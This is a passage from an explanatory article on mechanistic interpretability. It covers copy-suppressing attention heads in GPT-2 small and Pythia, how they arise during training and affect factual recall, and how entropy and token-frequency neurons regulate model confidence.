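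- The OV part keeps only the effect of each contribution on the token it came from, and only if that effect is negative. If $r_S$ is the vector that the head writes after attending to token $S$, and $\hat u_S$ is the unembedding vector of $S$ scaled to length one, the ablation replaces $r_S$ with $\min(0,\, r_S \cdot \hat u_S)\,\hat u_S$.

In "All's fair in love and", the head may keep lowering "love" in response to "love", and it loses the rest of its output.

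The researchers then compared the model's predictions before and after the ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \log \frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t},$$

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are identical. With $\overline D_{\text{CSPA}}$ as the average divergence under this copy-suppression-preserving ablation and $\overline D_{\text{MA}}$ as the average when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect altogether, the share of the effect explained is

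$$1 - \frac{\overline D_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline D_{\text{MA}}}.$$

The result on web text was 76.9%. Restricting only the OV part gave 81.1%, and restricting only the QK part gave 95.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head can write.

Some of what the OV part of the ablation deletes is probably a looser form of suppression. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In nine tenths of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of it, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another verb form. One text begins with "Berkeley", which the tokenizer splits because no space comes before it. Later, the head attends to the fragment "keley" and lowers the score of the separate token " Berkeley", which includes the space. The OV part of the ablation would discard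 this effect.

The 76.9% figure is a ratio of two averages, so it does not mean that the head suppresses a copy 76.9% of the time. Predictions that the head affects strongly count for more. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the output most, the ablation explains 88.1% of the head's effect.

KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens with a low predicted probability. If the actual next token has a probability of 0.01% and removing the head halves it, the loss rises by 0.69, but that token adds less than 0.0001 to the divergence. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with loss. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on loss, which measures its average benefit, but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss on individual predictions. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure but not in the absolute one.

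The researchers ran the same ablation on the other heads in layers 9 to 11, and many scored above 50%, though none scored as high as head 10.7. Its score should therefore not be compared with a baseline of zero. Because a head can score fairly high without being a copy-suppressing head, the tables from the weights are needed to support the interpretation.

### The prediction explains only part of the attention

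The QK part of the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for likely tokens. It shows that the head attends mostly to tokens the model is predicting, but not how the head computes those weights.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each earlier token using only the part of the query's input that lies along that token's unembedding vector. This should have changed little if the head used only the prediction. The recalculated version explained only 25% of the head's effect, compared with 95.2% for the QK part of the ablation, which also leaves the OV circuit unchanged. Including the directions of closely related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token raised the figure to 61%.

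This improved version still gave clearly different predictions from the real model in 57 of 6,000 test cases. In 39 of the 57, the head's main target was a capitalised word, a far higher share than in ordinary text. The researchers think that the head is still suppressing copies in these cases, and that their calculation fails to detect the prediction.

The tables also oversimplify the keys. On the predictions where the head is most useful, its two main targets received 0.21 of the attention on average. Using only the effective embedding for their keys typically cut this by 0.09. Using keys computed by passing each token through all the earlier layers, without information from its neighbours, cut it by 0.06.

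In their post, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing call the query input the main limitation of the project. They had long believed that the head relied on the predicted token's direction, because every experiment had supported this until an intervention that removed everything except that direction showed that it did not.

### From induction to anti-induction

Copy suppression can make a head look like an induction head with the opposite effect. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few such heads in models with more than 16 layers. On repeated random tokens, these heads attended where an induction head would but had negative copying scores. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. In a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely as the next token.

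The rule for copy suppression would produce this behaviour without any search for repeated sequences. After "plum river desk plum", the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "river" and raise its score. Layer 10 then receives "river" as a prediction, so head 10.7 attends to "river" and lowers it. Both kinds of head attend from the second "plum" to "river", but they find it in different ways:

| At the second "plum" | Induction head | Copy-suppressing head |
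|---|---|---|
| Query | the current token, "plum" | the current prediction, "river" |
| Matching part of the key at "river" | the record that "plum" came before | "river" itself |
| Effect on "river" | raises its score | lowers its score |

On this account, a copy-suppressing head gets a high prefix-matching score because induction heads have already done the matching, although the attention pattern alone does not show this.

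The evidence on random tokens is a correlation. Across models from several families, McDougall and colleagues compared each head's anti-induction score with how much it lowers the correct name's score in IOI. Among heads with positive values on both measures, the two were strongly correlated, and in GPT-2 small head 10.7 ranked first on both. The two tests share almost nothing except a token that the model is about to copy, so a general rule explains the results better than two separate skills. A more direct test would switch off the induction heads and check whether 10.7 still attends to "river".

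The researchers ran this kind of test on the name movers in IOI. In the usual example sentence, the name movers write "Mary" at END, and the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attend to "Mary" more than to the first "John". When the researchers replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names, the gap in attention between the two names shrank to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads therefore attend to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it. They lower the score of the right answer in this task because that answer is a copy, but not by enough to change the model's choice.

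Copy suppression depends on the name movers' output, so when researchers ablate the name movers, there is less to suppress. This drop in suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

The name movers provide a closer look at the unexplained part of the query. The difference between head 10.7's attention scores for the two names is

$$\Delta s = q^\top W_{QK}^{10.7}\,(k_{\text{IO}} - k_{\text{S1}}),$$

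where $q$ is the residual stream at END and each $k$ is the residual stream at one of the names. This splits into one term for each pair of earlier components, and the largest terms combine name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the query with MLP 0 in the keys, as the account predicts.

McDougall and colleagues then split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a remainder that does not directly affect the logit of "Mary". The remainder contributed slightly more to the difference in attention. Increasing either part of head 9.9's output in the query made the negative heads attend more to "Mary". The prediction of "Mary" therefore has a causal effect on the negative heads' attention, but so does the remainder, which the logit lens would not show and whose content is unknown.

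These heads suppress a copied token whether or not it is correct. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether heads such as 10.7 and 11.10 specifically oppose false statements. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then asked for the same fact. Strengthening the heads' attention to the false answer made the model give the true one more often. But when the prompt stated the true answer, the heads suppressed that too.

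### How heads 10.7 and 11.10 interact

Head 11.10, one layer after head 10.7, also suppresses copies. Because of the second step of the rule, its activity depends on what 10.7 has already done. Once 10.7 has lowered "love", the prediction that reaches layer 11 is weaker, so 11.10 attends less to "love". If 10.7 is removed, the prediction is not weakened and 11.10 suppresses more. The measured effect of removing 10.7 alone therefore tends to understate how much it normally suppresses.

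McDougall and colleagues tested the connection by letting head 10.7 act on the logits as usual while removing its output from the input to later components. Head 11.10 should then suppress "love" as though 10.7 had not already lowered its score, so the model would suppress the word twice. The loss rose about twice as much as it did when 11.10 still received 10.7's output. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on loss therefore passes through 11.10.

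The same comparison showed little difference in KL divergence, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that KL divergence is insensitive to unlikely tokens, but they did not establish this. Most of head 10.7's effect on loss goes directly to the logits, so its influence on head 11.10 is a small part of its role in the model.

### Effects on entropy and calibration

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more concentrated, but head 10.7 spreads them out. McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of the final probabilities before and after subtracting each head's output. Entropy is higher when the model divides probability among more tokens, and head 10.7 raised it most clearly of all the heads.

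Lowering the score of a copied token does not always raise the entropy of the prediction. In the example with logits of 4 for "love" and 3 for "war", the entropy is 0.58. Lowering the logit for "love" by 1 makes the two words equally likely and raises the entropy to 0.69. Lowering it by 3 makes "war" much more likely than "love" and reduces the entropy to 0.37. The effect depends on how strongly the head acts and on how close the logits of the alternatives are.

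Head 11.10 also raised entropy noticeably, as did 8.10, which the researchers list as a negative head. In IOI, 8.10 is an S-inhibition head and acts mainly through the name movers. Its effect on entropy comes from what it writes directly to the output on ordinary text, so one head can have both roles.

When a well-calibrated model gives tokens a probability of 70%, they are correct 70% of the time. The researchers measured GPT-2 small's overconfidence on a scale from 0, for perfect calibration, to 1, for a model that is always certain. Most heads increase this score, while head 10.7 reduces it more than any other head.

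The paper appears to describe this result backwards. It says that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident. The entropy result supports the view that 10.7 lowers the model's confidence. Some final-layer MLP neurons, known as entropy neurons, can also lower confidence, though they hardly change which token the model ranks highest.

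### Why negative heads form

It seems wasteful for one set of heads to raise a token's score and another to lower it, when the model could have learned to copy less. McDougall and colleagues offer three tentative hypotheses for why this happens.

The first hypothesis is that negative heads form to limit overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 if the token is correct. If it is wrong, the same change makes the correct token about ten times less likely and raises the loss by 2.3. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is wrong less than about once in 250 cases. The entropy and calibration results fit this hypothesis, but they describe the trained model, and an effect that is useful at the end of training may not be why the head developed. The hypothesis also does not explain why the head acts on tokens that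 are already in the text, since overconfidence can affect any prediction, including words that have not appeared yet.

Another possibility is that negative heads correct naive copying. After a text mentions "Adobe", the word is much more likely to appear again, so simple heads that copy earlier words are useful on average. But they also promote "Adobe" where the grammar requires "passwords". A later head can correct this by acting only when a copied word has become a strong prediction. This would explain why negative heads target those words, and naive copying would produce errors like "love and love".

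It also predicts that copying develops before suppression, or along with it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that copying came first in three Pythia models of different sizes. Heads that copied the repeated name in IOI were already hurting performance before a suppressing head became active. Why copying comes first is still unknown.

The remaining hypothesis is that negative heads might have formed to correct a side effect of GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Because the matrix is shared, a token's starting vector points in the direction that predicts the same token, so without a correction the model would tend to repeat each token immediately. McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and in Stanford's retrained versions of it, which all share the matrix. They also found weaker copy suppression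 in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so sharing the matrix may strengthen negative heads but is not necessary for them. The Pythia results also show that negative heads do not require dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged it to develop components that compensate for one another.

Head 10.7 mostly does not suppress function words. These exceptions in its OV circuit do not help to choose between the three hypotheses, because each can explain them. Seeing "of" once does not make it more likely later, so there is little naive copying to correct. Function words also have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which weakens their tendency to repeat themselves and may make confident predictions of them less common.

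The naive copying hypothesis has the most support, since it explains both which tokens the head targets and why the head appears in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. It is compatible with the overconfidence hypothesis, because a model can be overconfident about a word it has copied. To distinguish between the hypotheses, McDougall and colleagues suggest examining model checkpoints from when a negative head is just forming. If overconfidence is the cause, the head should at first correct errors that the model made with near certainty. If the shared matrix is the cause, the head should at first attend mainly to the current token.

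## When suppressing a copy helps and when it hurts

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the correct name because earlier layers already predict it and it appears in the text. The same suppression helps when the copied word is wrong. When the text contains both a right and a wrong candidate, suppression helps if the head lowers the wrong one's score more.

A simplified formula shows how this works in IOI. Suppose a suppressing head at END lowers a name's logit by $c$ for each unit of attention it gives that name. If $a$ is the attention to each position, the head changes the logit difference by

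$$c\,(a_{\text{S1}} + a_{\text{S2}} - a_{\text{IO}}).$$

With $c = 5$, a head that puts 0.4 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on the two mentions of "John" combined lowers the logit difference by 1.5. A head that puts 0.2 on each of the three positions raises it by 1, because "John" occupies two of them.

GPT-2 small is like the first case. By the time head 10.7 acts, the name movers have raised "Mary" well above "John", so the head attends mostly to "Mary". Head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium attends only to S2, so it lowers "John" and helps.

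### Suppressing heads in Pythia

Suppression also helps in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) explain that both names already have high scores before Pythia's copy-suppressing heads act, and these heads then lower the score of the name that occurs more often. This resembles the case above in which the head divides its attention equally.

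Equal attention cannot be the whole explanation. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, head 8.9, a suppressing head, gives 93% of its attention to S2, although S1 contains the same name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a prompt in which no name repeats, and the head's attention to S2 fell to 68%. The direct connection from that layer to the head carried almost none of the effect, so other components must pass the information on. That information could be that the name is a repeat, or it could be which name is at S2. The two prompts differ in both respects, so the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

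The evidence that suppression helps in Pythia is limited in two ways. First, Tigges and colleagues counted a head as copy-suppressing if McDougall and colleagues' ablation explained more than 10% of its effect, a low threshold compared with the 76.9% explained for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Second, in their step-by-step analysis of the circuit, they kept only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference, which would exclude any suppressing head that hurts. The results therefore show that some suppressing heads in Pythia help, but not that all do.

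### When the parts of the circuit appear

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit through training by searching each checkpoint for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, then measured how strongly the heads in each circuit showed a given behaviour.

In most models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers follow between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model learns the task or just before. Copy-suppressing heads appear over the same period, but how quickly they form and how strong they become vary more from model to model.

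Beyond a certain size, larger models do not learn IOI sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learn it fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models follow a curve more like that of the 160-million model. The 70-million model never learns it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how quickly the heads can form, and therefore to how soon any model can learn the task.

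Individual heads change roles during training. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M becomes a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stops being one at about 30 billion, when other heads take over. But the overall sequence of steps stays much the same. In all the models tested, name movers and copy-suppressing heads account for more than 70% of the heads' direct effect on the answer. The earlier steps vary a little. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits.

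Some head labels are also approximate. Tigges and colleagues call head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases on ordinary text.

### A stage at which Pythia prefers the wrong name

Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from early checkpoints mostly meaningless, because the model cannot yet do the task. Dahiya and Blondin found that models do worse than chance during this early period. At step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M ranks the correct name above the repeated one in 31.7% of prompts. Its average logit difference is −0.753, compared with 3.790 at the end of training.

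The model still rarely outputs "John", since its top prediction is neither name in 98.7% of prompts. It gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. Its general ability is also still improving, as its loss on ordinary text falls steadily from step 1,000 to step 10,000. Nine other training runs of the same model also dipped, with an average accuracy of 27.7% at their lowest points.

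To find where the problem arises, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at S2, in layers 3 to 5, with its value from a prompt with a new name at that position. At step 2,000, this raised the logit difference by 0.953, enough to make the model favor the correct name on average. In the fully trained model, the same replacement lowered it by 4.123. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect at both stages. The information at S2 is therefore harmful early in training and essential later. The effect did not reverse at any of the other three positions they tested.

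### The heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for heads that push the early model towards the repeated name. They replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the repeated name and an unrelated one. This left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. In a separately trained 160M model, 12 heads qualified.

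They then kept these sets fixed and tested them on new names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output at END with its average over prompts without a repeated name. The logit difference rose by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three official models and by 0.18 in the separately trained one.

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the heads copy a name, since an improvement of this kind does not show that they do. They replaced only the values the heads read at S1 with values from a prompt that had a different name there, and left S2 unchanged. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the original repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The heads therefore carry the identity of the name at S1 to END.

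Replacing the selected heads had a much larger effect than replacing similar heads in Pythia-160M, but hardly any larger in the separately trained model. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 comparison sets from other heads in the same layers, matched for their attention to the names and the strength of their output. In Pythia-160M, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.09 on this test, while no comparison set raised it by more than 0.06. In the separately trained model, the increase was 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best comparison set.

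These experiments do not show that the copying heads are induction heads. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads by their effect on the answer and did not test them for prefix matching on repeated random tokens. The heads' behaviour at END also differs from simple induction, which would predict "the" after the final "to", not "John". Going by the timing that Tigges and colleagues report, induction heads have probably formed by then, but other heads could be responsible for the copying.

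The early preference for "John" does not seem to come from an extra boost for repeated names either. Putting the same name at both S1 and S2 raised its logit by less than the sum of the effects of putting it at each position alone. Dahiya and Blondin also found a direction at S2 that distinguishes repeated names from new ones, but removing that direction lowered accuracy.

### The suppressing head develops later

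To find the head that later counteracts the copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average in the fully trained models and chose the head for which this lowered the logit difference most. These were head 8.9 in the 160M model, 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. All three attend from END to S2 and directly lower the repeated name's score.

At step 2,000, head 8.9 gives S2 less than 1% of its attention and has almost no effect on the repeated name's logit. Its attention to S2 rises to 85% by step 3,000, as accuracy recovers, and is 93% at the end of training. In the 410M model, the head's attention to S2 rises from 6% to 72% but then falls to 34%.

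Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's parameters from the fully trained model into the early one and left everything else unchanged:

| Model | Early logit difference | With the mature head's parameters | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% |

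In all three models, this one head reversed the average preference, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left Pythia-160M below chance, so the head has to learn a different computation rather than just strengthen its existing one.

The suppressing head is only part of the solution. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced it in the fully trained models, accuracy stayed between 78% and 99%. In the 410M model, transplanting it with eight heads that promote the correct name closed 88.1% of the gap.

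Dahiya and Blondin also studied two models from Stanford with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Replacing the "mature suppressing head" lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one and 1.51 in the other. In the second model, this is also head 10.7, but the shared number is a coincidence because the two models learned their weights separately. The researchers chose these heads by how much replacing them lowered the logit difference, and a name mover could meet the same criterion. The results therefore don't establish that suppression helps in the Stanford models and hurts in OpenAI's version. That comparison would need evidence that the heads in the Stanford models attend to the repeated name and lower its score.

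### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops before suppression. They suggest that suppression may be useful only once the model has something to suppress, or that the order may depend on the training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change the data or interfere with copying during training, then see how suppression changes.

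Their own small training experiments suggest that the training data matters. They trained eight-layer models on Wikipedia text with some sequences replaced by IOI sentences. When these made up 5% or 15% of the sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped below chance and then recovered to about 90%. With 30%, the models were already above chance at the first check after training began, and with none, they never learned the task.

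Dahiya and Blondin also built a task in which the model usually has to repeat the last symbol but occasionally has to choose the middle one. All ten models they trained on it went through a similar dip, so a common rule that favors copying, combined with a rarer exception, is enough to produce the pattern. But Dahiya and Blondin did not identify the heads involved in these experiments, and they limit their detailed account of copying and suppression to the three official Pythia models.

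### When the context contradicts a fact

In IOI, both candidates appear in the prompt. Suppressing a copy can also favor a word that the model only recalls from training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small scored the copied word above the fact in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

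Ortu and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the two candidates. The heads that most strongly favored the copied word included 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers of the IOI circuit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 provided about 70% of the total contribution in the other direction. Attention heads mattered more than MLP layers in this comparison, although MLP neurons also affect such conflicts.

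Like the copying heads, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend mainly to "Google", but they lower its score. They do not retrieve the fact or raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

They also strengthened the two heads by multiplying their attention from the last position to the copied word by 5. Factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%. This shows how much the heads can affect the answer, but it doesn't measure their normal effect. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so any attention weight above 0.2 becomes greater than 1, which cannot happen in the unmodified model.

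It is also debatable whether "Apple" is the right answer after "Redefine", since a reader could take the prompt as an instruction to accept the new statement. However, GPT-2 small seems to mostly repeat the statement whatever the opening word is. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced "Redefine" with words such as "Verify", "Review" and "Fact Check", and the share of factual answers stayed between 2% and 6%.

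### Whether the heads detect falsehoods

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress true copied words as well as false ones. Campregher and colleagues showed this with prompts that state the fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". The share of factual answers fell as they strengthened the heads. In GPT-2 small, it was below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

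The heads help more on false statements than they hurt on true ones, but this can happen even if they respond to both in the same way. When the statement is true, the model's memory supports the same word as the context, so that word's score is further above the others and can fall more before another word scores higher.

Suppressing a copy produces a correct answer only if the model has a good alternative. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the fact in 71% of these prompts but in 23% of the prompts where the name didn't contain the answer. In 45% of those, it gave neither the fact nor the copied falsehood. Much of the apparent improvement in factual recall may therefore come from copying a different word in the prompt. The contrast is smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which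 is better at recalling facts. When the subject's name didn't contain the answer, strengthening Pythia's suppressing heads raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Dotsinski and colleagues found a related problem in the data, which Ortu and colleagues had intended to limit to facts the model could already recall. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top prediction was the fact for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues still saw factual answers rise from 5% to 46%. But the fact became more common than the copied falsehood only for subjects such as cars and computers, where product names often contain the company's name.

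### The effect of wording and model size

If the heads suppress copying, their influence should depend on how strongly the prompt encourages copying. Campregher and colleagues tested this by changing the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and leaving the second unchanged. With its heads unmodified, GPT-2 small then gave the factual answer in 22% of prompts, up from 4%. Multiplying the heads' attention by 5 raised this to 77%, compared with 50% when the sentences matched.

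Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of these prompts, about as often as it did on the original prompts with the heads strengthened. Combining the question format with strengthened heads prevented most of the copying but raised the share of factual answers only to 64%. Of the 4,329 prompts, 2,751 received the fact, 175 received the copied falsehood, and about 1,400 received some other answer. The success rate is 94% if those other answers are excluded.

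The method worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, 27.20, that strongly favored the copied word, but no head that favored the fact as strongly. Disabling head 27.20, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the fact, raised the share of factual answers from 15% to at most 22%. The competition may involve more heads in this model, or the logit lens may fail to identify the important ones.

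Averaging over kinds of question could also hide important heads. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 favors the copied word when the answer is a place and the fact when it is a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search for the heads with the largest average effect would miss it. In GPT-2 small, the main heads vary in strength with the type of answer, but each consistently favors either the copied word or the fact.

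## How MLP layers adjust confidence in a copied token

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with its MLP layers intact, and tested the MLPs in an appendix. The model still did the task well when they mean-ablated any single MLP layer except the first. Without the first layer, it favored "John" over "Mary". Removing all eleven later layers at once had a similar effect, lowering the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

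The result for the first layer is unsurprising, since later heads rely on its output to identify each token. The results for the later layers are harder to interpret. These layers may do overlapping work, so removing any one of them has little effect, or the heads may fail because replacing eleven layers changes their input too much. Wang and colleagues left the question open.

After attention heads have raised a copied token's score, the last MLP layer can also change the token's probability while leaving the token as the top prediction.

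### How entropy neurons lower confidence

An MLP layer consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation $n_i$, and adds a fixed vector $w_i$ multiplied by that number:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i n_i(x)\, w_i + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. In the final layer, a few neurons have a very long $w_i$ that hardly favors any token over another. This is odd, because training penalises large weights, so a model should keep them only if they are useful. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons and suspected that they control confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how:

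1. When the neuron is active, it adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. The vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, so it has little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are of this kind.
3. The vector makes the residual stream longer. Before the unembedding, a final normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the stream by its standard deviation, which is now larger. The part of the stream that carries the prediction therefore shrinks.
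4. All the logits shrink by about the same factor, and the softmax spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose the final residual vector has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The total length becomes 5, so normalisation shrinks each logit to three fifths of its previous value.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
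|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 5.0 | 91.8% | 3.0 | 78.6% |
| "desk" | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 17.5% |
| "fork" | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 3.9% |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy roughly doubles, from 0.30 to 0.62. A negative head such as 10.7 would instead lower only the score of "river".

Direct logit attribution usually treats the normalisation as a fixed rescaling, so by that measure entropy neurons do almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measured each neuron's effect twice. They replaced its activation with the average and recorded the change in loss, first with the normalisation recalculated (the total effect, TE) and then with its divisor frozen (the direct effect, DE). The share that depends on the normalisation is

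$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

The two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but the total effect was much larger for six entropy neurons. The share was around 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so most of the effect in those two families arises in some other way.

Differences in training may explain this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared Pythia-160M trained with and without dropout and found that the unembedding maps some directions closer to zero with dropout. They suggest that dropout helps entropy neurons form, though models trained without it can have them too.

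### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by dividing by a fixed number instead of the current standard deviation. They changed one normalisation step at a time and continued training the model in between, because removing all of them at once destroys its performance.

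In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss. In the version without normalisation, it made no difference. That model was also more confident: its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval.)

Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large to come from the loss of entropy neurons alone, and that other components may also calibrate less well without normalised inputs. The extra training itself weakened the entropy neurons, even in a control model that kept its normalisation. But the neurons lost their effect completely only when the normalisation was removed, which strongly supports the proposed mechanism.

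The same experiments show how much freezing the normalisation can distort measurements of attention heads. In the original GPT-2 small, a head's direct logit attribution differed from its actual direct effect by an average of 49% of that effect. The two agreed exactly in the model without normalisation.

### What the neurons do on ordinary text

Stolfo and colleagues examined one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 in layer 11, by capping its activation at its average. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly but strongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates and reduces the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B has the same effect.

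This kind of hedging may not explain why a model's confidence changes when developers train it to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after such training and finds largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. However, the comparison covers only the neurons' output weights, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after training.

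### Token frequency neurons

A model with little information about the next token can do fairly well by predicting each token in proportion to how common it is. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident the model is, the closer its predictions come to these overall frequencies. They then looked for neurons that control this. From the model's published training data, they calculated each token's frequency $p_t$ and defined a direction in the logits,

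$$v_t = \log p_t - \overline{\log p},$$

where the bar denotes the average over the vocabulary. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits favors common tokens such as "the", and subtracting it favors rare ones.

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the logits can change the ranking of tokens, unlike rescaling the logits uniformly. If the logit for "river" is 1 higher than the logit for "the", and $v$ is 3 higher for "the", then adding half of $v$ puts "the" ahead by 0.5.

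To identify the neurons, the researchers mean-ablated each final-layer neuron, then restored the original amount of $v$ in the logits. If restoring it removed most of the ablation's effect on loss, the neuron worked mainly by shifting predictions along $v$. They found such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small, although in GPT-2 small the entropy neurons did more than these neurons to move predictions towards or away from the token frequencies.

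Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common tokens. This moves predictions towards the token frequencies because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Induction can easily make a model overconfident, because a long repetition makes the next token seem almost certain. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages of web text, each repeated immediately. The model's loss and entropy both dropped sharply on the second copy. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, and entropy neurons were among the final-layer neurons that changed most.

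The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation on the second copy to its average on the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron's response to the repetition normally makes the model much less certain.

Copying always gives the right answer in this test, so hedging can only make the model's predictions worse. Hedging becomes useful in ordinary text, where a repetition may end at any point. Some entropy neurons instead respond to repetition by making the model slightly more confident, as shown by the small rise in entropy when neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 were clipped.

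To test whether induction heads cause these responses, Stolfo and colleagues chose heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, which have the three highest prefix-matching scores. They forced each head to attend only to the first token, where induction heads usually attend when they have nothing to copy. As a control, they did the same to heads in layers 5 and 6 that also attend mostly to the first token but have low prefix-matching scores.

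| Heads forced to attend to the first token | Activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| 5.1 | about 4 |
| 5.5 or 6.9 alone | little change |
| 5.1 together with 5.5 or 6.9 | close to its level on the first copy |

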